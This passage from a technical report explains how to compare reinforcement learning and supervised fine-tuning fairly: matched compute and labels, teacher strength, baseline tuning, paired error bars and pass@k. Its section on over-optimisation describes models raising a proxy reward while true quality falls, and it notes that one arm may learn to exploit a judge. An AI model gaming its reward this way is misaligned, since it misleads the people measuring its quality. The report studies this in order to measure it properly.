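The other choices depend on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that GRPO learns more from its samples than rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) does should match prompts and rollouts and let the number of steps differ. A developer deciding which method to pay for cares more about total compute and labels. No experiment can match everything in the table, so it makes sense to match what the claim requires and report the rest.

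### A compute example

A common rule of thumb is that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, roughly 2N for the forward pass and 4N to compute the gradients. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that is about 8×10⁹ operations per generated token and 2.4×10¹⁰ per training token.

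Suppose GRPO and RFT each sample 19,200 rollouts of 1,000 tokens. GRPO trains on each rollout once, while RFT keeps 40% of its rollouts and trains on those for two epochs. A third arm uses ordinary negative log-likelihood (NLL) training on 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens for three epochs. These figures are invented and leave out the compute used to read the prompts.

| Arm | Tokens generated | Tokens trained on | Generation | Training | Total operations |
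|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0 | 3.0 million | 0 | 0.7×10¹⁷ | 0.7×10¹⁷ |
| RFT | 19.2 million | 15.4 million | 1.5×10¹⁷ | 3.7×10¹⁷ | 5.2×10¹⁷ |
| GRPO | 19.2 million | 19.2 million | 1.5×10¹⁷ | 4.6×10¹⁷ | 6.1×10¹⁷ |

GRPO uses about 18% more compute than RFT and 8.5 times as much as NLL training. To match GRPO's compute, NLL training would need about 26 epochs on its 1,000 demonstrations, which would probably cause overfitting, or three epochs on about 8,500 demonstrations, which would require people to write another 7,500. Methods matched on compute would therefore differ in either epochs or labels.

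Small changes in the training recipe can reverse which method uses more compute. Training RFT for four epochs would take 8.9×10¹⁷ in compute, well above GRPO. If half of GRPO's groups had no signal and it skipped training on them, its compute would fall to 3.8×10¹⁷. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, for example, RFT trained on more responses than GRPO, counting repeats, even though their rollouts were matched.

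Calculating the reward also takes compute. A program that compares answers with a key needs almost none, but a reward model has to process every response. A reward model with 4 billion parameters would add 1.5×10¹⁷ operations, bringing the total to 7.7×10¹⁷ for GRPO and 6.8×10¹⁷ for RFT. One with 20 billion parameters would add 7.7×10¹⁷, more than the rest of GRPO requires. Training the smaller reward model for one epoch on 10,000 pairs of 1,000-token responses would take another 4.8×10¹⁷, although that compute could be spread over several experiments. A KL penalty also requires the reference model to process each response, which adds 1.5×10¹⁷.

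Operation counts don't fully reflect running time or money spent. Models generate text one token at a time, which usually uses hardware less efficiently than training, so generation takes a larger share of the hours than of the operations. A judge that searches the web also adds search fees. *Features as Rewards* gets its rewards from small networks that take the language model's internal activations as input. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search as the judge, the searches alone would have cost an estimated $344,064.

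The $3,818 excludes the cost of the labels used to train the small networks. Gemini produced those labels by grading about 659,000 responses with web search. At the same price per search, and with one search per response, that would cost about $23,000. The method is still far less expensive than using Gemini throughout, but most of its cost comes before RL begins.

### Who wrote the demonstrations

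Two arms can have the same prompts, the same number of examples and similar compute, and still learn from sources of very different quality. This often happens in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model replaces the people who compare responses. A teacher model writes the demonstrations for SFT, and a critic model chooses between pairs of responses. If the critic is stronger than the teacher, a gain from the reinforcement learning stage may come only from access to a better model.

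Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this with prompts from ShareGPT, a popular dataset whose responses came from GPT-3.5. Earlier work had often combined such data with feedback from the stronger GPT-4. They compared three arms on the same prompts:

1. SFT on GPT-3.5's responses to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as the critic.
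3. SFT on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts.

In the second arm, SFT used only 10% of the prompts because training on the rest had improved it very little in a test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

An evaluator model then compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. For every base model, AI feedback raised the win rate above that of SFT on GPT-3.5's responses, often by more than 10 points. But SFT on GPT-4's responses matched or beat the RLAIF pipeline for every base model. SFT also matched or beat RLAIF when Claude served as both critic and teacher. When the demonstrations came from GPT-4, adding GPT-4's feedback did not significantly improve results further in the main example. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weaker teacher explains virtually all of the apparent gain from RL.

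A demonstration also contains far more information than a preference, because a response GPT-4 writes can have hundreds of tokens to imitate, while its choice between two responses is a single yes-or-no decision. Giving both arms the same number of prompts therefore didn't equalize how much they could learn from GPT-4.

The design favored RLAIF in some ways. Each preference pair included a response from the teacher, which gave better results than pairing two samples from the SFT model, and GPT-4 served as both critic and evaluator. But this may have helped the SFT arm too, since GPT-4 might prefer text that resembles its own. An independent judge would have made the comparison more convincing.

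The finding may not extend to human feedback. Sharma and colleagues point out that people find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, whereas a language model may need more compute to compare two long responses than to write one. The same labelling budget could therefore favour preferences when people do the labelling and demonstrations when a model does it.

### When RL beats a stronger teacher

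RL can also outperform SFT when SFT learns from a stronger model than the one that scores responses for RL. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to follow instructions with explicit requirements such as length limits or forbidden words. For each prompt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions. GPT-OSS-20B then answered the questions for each response, and the RL reward was the share of requirements that the response met. The SFT arm imitated responses from GPT-OSS-120B, which has six times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B.

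| Arm | IFEval (instructions) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| SFT on the 120B model's responses | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
| GRPO with the 20B verifier | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |

SFT produced 78% of GRPO's gain on instruction following but lowered both mathematics scores, while GRPO raised them. A weak teacher can't explain GRPO's lead here. The lead on IFEval is only 2.3 points. The test has 541 prompts, so the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points if IFEval is scored by prompt. The gap in mathematics is larger, at 6 points (30 problems) on MATH500.

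The RL arm also had help from a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the checklists. In a separate test after 200 training steps, GRPO reached 82.4 on IFEval with those checklists, but only 75.1 with checklists written by the starting model. Most of the gain with the 20B verifier therefore depended on the DeepSeek-R1 checklists. A fairer SFT arm would use them too, keeping only the GPT-OSS-120B responses that meet every requirement.

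Tuning may also have affected the results. Dash and colleagues tried several learning rates for RL and reported the best run in each setting, but they describe no similar search for SFT. A lower learning rate or fewer epochs might have reduced the drop in mathematics scores. They attribute the drop to SFT forcing the model to match another model's outputs, which is plausible, but results from a single SFT recipe can't establish that SFT in general has this effect.

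These results are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues, because the two studies used different methods. Dash and colleagues used on-policy RL and requirements that are easy to check one at a time, while Sharma and colleagues used DPO and overall judgements of quality. Both sets of results suggest including an SFT arm trained on responses from the best model used in any other arm, whether the other arm uses that model to write responses, compare them or write the grading criteria.

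### Tuning the baseline at least as hard

A researcher who develops a new method usually knows it well and has tried many settings for it, but may try only one or two for the baseline. The new method can then score higher even if the two are equally good. Suppose each method's scores across settings follow a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of two settings will score 1.1 points above the mean and the best of 20 will score 3.7 points above it, so the method with 20 tries will look 2.6 points better.

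A fresh test set only partly solves this problem. It would remove the 2.6-point lead if the differences between settings were just noise. But if some settings really are better, the lead would remain, because no one searched for the baseline's best setting.

The SFT arm in *Features as Rewards*, described earlier, was run with two learning rates and evaluated on one seed. In the simpler of two test settings, where the model's corrections don't go back into the text it is writing, SFT reduced false statements by 9.6% and RL by 31%. Tuning alone probably couldn't close that gap, but the SFT arm also processed far fewer responses, about 353,000 counting repeats, while the RL arm sampled about 11.8 million.

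The number of SFT steps also suggests that this arm trained only on the starting model's own responses that Gemini had judged successful, roughly 176,500 of them. If so, the baseline was effectively one round of RFT, and much of RL's advantage could come from fresh samples, as in the earlier comparisons between RL and RFT.

The researchers had also tried SFT earlier, on corrections only. They tested a variety of settings but stopped because the share of errors the model fixed rose by only about 2 to 4%. This is some evidence that SFT is weak on this task. But the RL method also went through earlier versions, and each round of fixes is a form of tuning that a count of final runs leaves out.

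The baseline should get at least as many tuning runs as the new method, with the same validation set, number of seeds and rule for choosing a checkpoint. If the tuning effort can't be equal, the baseline should get more, as RFT did in Chaudhry's 27-run sweep. A win for the new method is then harder to dismiss, though a loss could be due to the baseline's extra tuning.

In the example above, one GRPO run uses as much compute as eight or nine NLL runs, so giving each method the same number of runs doesn't give them equal compute. An equal number of runs is the right comparison for testing whether GRPO is the better algorithm. But to test whether a developer with a fixed amount of hardware should choose GRPO, the comparison should also account for the compute used to search for good settings, which means trying eight or nine NLL settings for each GRPO setting.

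### Dividing one budget between SFT and RL

Many developers use both SFT and RL, so they have to decide how to split a budget between them. The best split depends on whether the budget is measured in compute or labels.

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied compute with a simple mathematical model in which a linear classifier makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, for example six. In SFT, the classifier gets a label for each decision, but some labels are wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only when all six decisions are right. A classifier that guesses at random earns a reward in 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of its attempts, so RL starts slowly. At 90% accuracy per decision, the figure rises to 53%.

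With 30% of the SFT labels wrong, SFT alone beat RL alone on small budgets but lost on larger ones. SFT followed by RL beat both at every budget in the range studied, because SFT got the classifier past RL's slow start and RL then avoided the errors in the labels. In a version with 20% of the labels wrong, the best share of compute for RL first rose and then fell as the total budget grew.

The point at which RL overtakes SFT depends heavily on the assumptions. RL's reward is always correct in this model, while the SFT labels often aren't. When Patel and colleagues made the labels perfect, SFT was the best use of the fine-tuning compute. They also assume that SFT and RL use the same compute per attempt, but by the rule of thumb above, a language model needs 8N operations to generate a token and train on it, and 6N to train on an existing one. They leave out the cost of obtaining labels.

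A small experiment supports the part about the slow start. When Patel and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on school mathematics with RL alone, the reward stayed near zero at first. When the model had some SFT before RL, the reward began to rise much sooner.

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured the training budget in labels instead of compute. They divided up to 15,000 annotated examples between SFT and a second stage, usually DPO and sometimes GRPO, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% going to SFT. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness.

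For each model and budget, they recorded every share that scored within a chosen percentage of the best result, rather than only the best share. With a tolerance of 10%, these shares covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. A share that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one too. When they tested all five shares on the smallest model and chose the middle of the acceptable range, that share scored within 5% of the best result on the larger model in 94.3% of cases.

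These results are useful for planning, but the division can still matter, because a tolerance of 10% is large compared with the effects in this report. If the best share scores 57, any share that scores at least 51.3 counts as nearly optimal, and that 5.7-point gap is almost half of the invented model's 12-point gain. The acceptable range generally widened with model size, but this may be partly arithmetic, since 10% of a higher score is more points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that larger models are inherently less sensitive to the division.

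They ignore training compute because labels usually cost much more. They estimate that a human annotation costs $0.50 to $1, while the compute to train on one example with SFT or DPO costs $0.00002 to $0.0003. Ignoring compute is harder to justify when a model writes the labels, at about $0.001 each, because training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO then adds up to 30% to the cost of each example. They also leave out the cost of searching for good settings.

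Wang and colleagues cite Raghavendra and colleagues (2025), who found that SFT does best with few labels and that preference training becomes more worthwhile as the number grows. Wang and colleagues' own analysis of model size provides little evidence about very small budgets, because they excluded results below 5,000 examples as too noisy.

Demonstrations often cost more than preferences, so Wang and colleagues also tested price ratios of up to 10 to 1, mainly on mathematics. The acceptable range generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. The researchers left out the option of spending nothing on SFT because it consistently did worse than the others.

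Prices also determine how much data the SFT baseline should get. Suppose a developer uses 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs. If both cost the same, the baseline should be trained on 10,000 demonstrations. If a demonstration costs five times as much as a pair, it should be trained on 6,000. If the baseline is trained on only the original 5,000, the full method may show a gain that spending the same money on more demonstrations might also have produced.

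## Measuring the difference and its uncertainty

Once every arm has had a fair budget, the researcher still has to choose a metric and decide whether the difference between two scores is larger than the noise. The training reward is a poor metric because reward-based training raises it directly, whether or not the responses get better, while a supervised arm may never have trained on it. Comparing models on that reward can therefore favour the reward-based arm even when both write equally good responses.

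### When the reward rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which responses get worse as the reward rises, judged by the standard the reward was supposed to represent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

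The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

RL: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted preferences little better than chance.

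RL moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so two arms with equal KL divergence may not have been optimised equally. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold standard was also a model of the same type as the proxies, so the experiment can't show how far human judgement would have diverged from either.

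Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the outside measure for DPO and similar methods. The RL formula fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Offline arms therefore need an outside measure too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes up the open question of how far training can safely go with a given amount of preference data.

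### Which measure to use instead

Where the task allows it, the best measure is an exact check against known answers on questions outside the training set. This check still depends on a program finding the answer in the text. When Lyu ran several public scoring programs on identical outputs, the largest and smallest gains for the same models and test differed by a median of 15 points. Scoring the stored outputs of both models with a second program is an easy check that needs no further training.

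For open-ended tasks, human comparison is the next best measure, because human preference is usually what the reward model is trained to predict. It is expensive because a precise comparison takes hundreds of judgements.

A reward model trained on separate preference data can score thousands of responses, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the training reward, particularly if both started from the same model. A general language model used as a judge ranks last because it may favour long answers or text like its own, and it has not been trained on the preferences in question.

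A judge becomes more useful if people check a sample of its decisions. If it makes the same kinds of error on both arms, the true gap in the share of good responses is the observed gap divided by J, the accuracy statistic from earlier. With a J of 0.50, an observed gap of 3 points means a true gap of 6, but the standard error also doubles. The correction fails if one arm has learned to exploit the judge, so people should check a sample from each arm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Feng and colleagues (2026), who developed a calibration method for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit.

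### Comparing two arms on the same questions

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, that is about 9 percentage points on 30 questions and 2.2 on 500. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on a 30-question test is compatible with a true accuracy from about 32% to 68%.

Two arms that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, because a hard question is usually hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking the difference on each question. The paired standard error, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also sets out, is then

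standard deviation of the question-level differences / √n

Suppose arm A, trained with a reward, scores 57% on 500 questions, and arm B, the best simpler arm, scores 54%. Both arms answer 245 questions correctly and both miss 190. A alone answers 40 correctly, and B alone answers 25. The difference is (40 − 25)/500, or 3.0 points. The question-level differences have a standard deviation of 0.36, so the paired standard error is 1.6 points and the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1. If we ignored the pairing, the interval would be twice as wide, from about −3.2 to 9.2.

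Even the paired result doesn't quite rule out a difference of zero. The test would need about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, if the arms disagreed as often as they did here.

Comparing many arms also increases the risk of false positives. Eight arms make 28 pairs, and if none of them differed, an average of 1.4 pairs would still pass a 5% significance test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these comparisons, corrects for this across every pair, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest of the 28 p-values to be below 0.05/28, or about 0.002, and then loosens the limit for each subsequent p-value.

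### Questions, samples and training runs

The uncertainty has three main sources, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source | What could have been different | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Question noise | The questions in the test | More questions, and pairing |
| Sampling noise | The responses the model happened to write | More responses per question |
| Training-seed noise | The random choices during training | More training runs |

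Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 15 questions and a 10% chance of solving each of another 15. With one response per question, the standard error of its average score is 9.1 points. With ten responses per question, the standard error falls only to 7.5 points, because the test still has 30 questions. Treating the 300 responses as independent would give 2.9 points, which is far too small. Both *evalci* and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore resample questions, keeping each question's responses together.

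Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Estimating how much a result depends on the training run requires repeated runs, not just more questions or responses. Suppose that retraining either arm with a new seed changes its true accuracy by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per arm, this contributes 2.1 points of standard error, which combines in quadrature with the 1.6 from the test to give 2.7. The interval for A's lead over B then widens to between about −2.2 and 8.2. Any claim about the two training methods should include this added error, though it can be left out when comparing only two particular saved models.

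### Settings that change a score

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much an unchanged model's score depends on the evaluation settings. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score on AIME 2024 by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

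The best prompt also varies by model. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template, while some base models may do better without one. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model, then using those settings on every test, with at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests. Temperature and top-p should be chosen on validation questions, since choosing them on the test would inflate both scores.

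An unsuitable evaluation setup often lowers the starting model's score more than the trained model's, because RL trains the model to work with the researchers' own prompt and answer format. Chandak and colleagues found that most of the seven RL papers they checked had understated the starting model's score. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the starting model's score in a better evaluation. They suspect that unsuitable prompts, temperatures, token limits and answer-extraction code caused the understated scores.

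In the random-rewards paper, one of the seven, Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Using the figures that Chandak and colleagues quote, the table shows how much the gains shrink when they are measured from the higher starting score.

| Reward | Reported gain in points | Gain over a 64.3% start |
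|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Format only | 16.4 | 1.1 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it subtracts a score in one setup from a score in another. A better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too. The reported gains are therefore unreliable, but the true gains remain unknown. Measuring them would require running both models in the same well-chosen setup, which outsiders can do only if researchers release the trained models.

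### Repeating the test on fresh problems

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran many released models in one setup, with ten evaluation seeds for the AIME tests and three for MATH-500. They included AIME 2025, which was newer than the AIME 2024 problems many researchers had used to judge progress. The table gives each RL model's gain over its starting model, in points.

| RL model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
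|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 | 12.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 | 19.3 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points that the Open-RS developers had reported on several tests didn't appear in the new evaluation. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which is consistent with both overfitting to the older test and the contamination discussed earlier. The gains of DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero carried over almost fully, so the problem doesn't affect all RL training.

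The drop is hard to interpret for individual models. AIME 2025 was harder, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved fewer than three of its 30 problems on average, so a modest improvement might not show. A fairer check would match old and new problems by the starting model's accuracy.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalises better than RL, but many of the SFT models they tested were trained on solutions from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. The advantage may therefore come from the teacher rather than the training method, as in the earlier comparison of AI feedback with demonstrations.

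### Pass@k and the limits of the starting model

A model can score higher on single attempts by solving new problems or by solving familiar ones more reliably. Researchers often use pass@k, computed with the estimator given earlier, to distinguish the two.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct and k is 4. Of the 70 possible sets of four responses, 15 contain no correct response, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, where c of n responses are correct, gives 0.68, and on average it underestimates the true value. Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test.

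In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They used pass@k, the percentage of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at k = 128. In a separate run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 but lowered pass@256.

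On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost every problem that the RL model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods make a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but don't give it new ways of reasoning. In contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to school mathematics problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of 25 such problems, the model had produced at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

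Guessing can still dominate the results of other tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives an example in which only 30 different answers occur, and the base model's pass@k reaches 100% after 8,192 attempts. Choosing among those 30 answers at random would find the right one within 128 attempts about 99% of the time. Another way to address guessing is to count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* does. By that measure, an RL-trained model could solve more mathematics problems than its base model. But a language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on the accuracy of those judgments.

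The crossover also doesn't always occur. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every k tested. In the same paper, a higher temperature or top-p improved pass@k at large k, so the point where two curves cross depends partly on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues had raised the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still led.

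The checkpoint from which RL starts may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint and improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, RL mainly sharpened the model's existing distribution. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the RL models' successes in six comparisons. But one model with unusually long RL training solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics.

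The evidence supports a weaker claim than Yue and colleagues make. RL in these experiments usually improved reliability much more than it extended the range of problems a model could solve, but it did sometimes extend that range. Pass@k at a large k also measures something few users experience. A model that solves every problem half the time and one that always solves the same half of the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%, but the first is better only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the ten.

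### Responses that run out of space

Most evaluations limit the number of tokens in a response and score an unfinished one as wrong. RL can therefore raise a score by teaching the model to finish in time. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL models with their starting models and split each gain into parts. Apart from a separate term for newly solved problems, accuracy is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do, so

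finishing gain = rise in the finishing rate × the RL model's accuracy when it finishes

reliability gain = the starting model's finishing rate × rise in accuracy when finished

Suppose the starting model finishes 70% of its responses and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 42%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 65% of those right, for a score of 58.5%. Finishing more responses accounts for 13 points of the gain, and getting more of the finished responses right accounts for 3.5.

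With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. Many starting models could answer the same problems with a higher token limit. Yang selected problems on which RL improved both finishing and accuracy at the smaller limit. The starting models scored 44% on these problems and the RL models scored 68%, but the starting models reached 80% when the limit was raised to about 64,000 tokens.

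When the starting model already finished nearly all its responses, most of the gain came from reliability. This was also true on 276 recent competition problems, some of which appeared after every model had been released. For recipes whose starting model finished at least 90% of its responses to these problems, reliability rose by an average of 8.1 points on the problems that both models finished. RL can therefore bring real gains on fresh problems even when models have enough space to answer.

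The trained models rarely solved problems that Yang counted as out of reach, meaning that the starting model finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong. After subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any test. However, a model that solves a problem only occasionally can easily fail all eight attempts. Of 121 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, the starting model solved 87 when it had 56 more attempts, and only three of the other 34 held up after further checks.

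These results mostly concern models that already wrote long reasoning before RL, so the proportions may differ for other starting models. Whatever the starting model, a researcher should report the share of unfinished responses in each arm and repeat the test with a larger limit if the shares differ.

### Lost variety and lost abilities

An average score can hide problems that a model stopped solving after training. In the paired example, A solved 40 questions that B missed and missed 25 that B solved. Reading those 25 may reveal a type of problem that A handles badly. Losses were common in Yang's study too. Across all the physics comparisons with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the RL model alone solved 392 cases and the starting model alone solved 457.

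Pass@k for moderate k is a simple test for lost variety in a model's responses. DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but by only 0.2 with ten. On another competition test, it led by 6.1 points with one attempt and trailed by 1.7 with ten. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of diversity across models, since pass@10 rarely fell by much. But DeepScaleR's advantage shrinks for a user who can sample ten responses and check them.

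Higher accuracy may not require losing so much variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) samples from the base model except at the about 4% of positions where the base and RL models' most probable tokens differ. There, it uses the RL model's choice. This recovered 90.5% of the RL gain, with more varied responses and better pass@k at large k than the RL model. The method needs both models at inference time, so it is better suited to diagnosis than to everyday use. Training on penalties alone, as described earlier, can also preserve pass@k.

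Abilities outside the training task need their own tests, chosen before training and scored for every arm. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, RL on mathematics preserved performance on six general tests, while SFT lowered it. Dash and colleagues found a similar contrast in their instruction-following experiment, where scoring only the target test would have missed the larger difference in mathematics.
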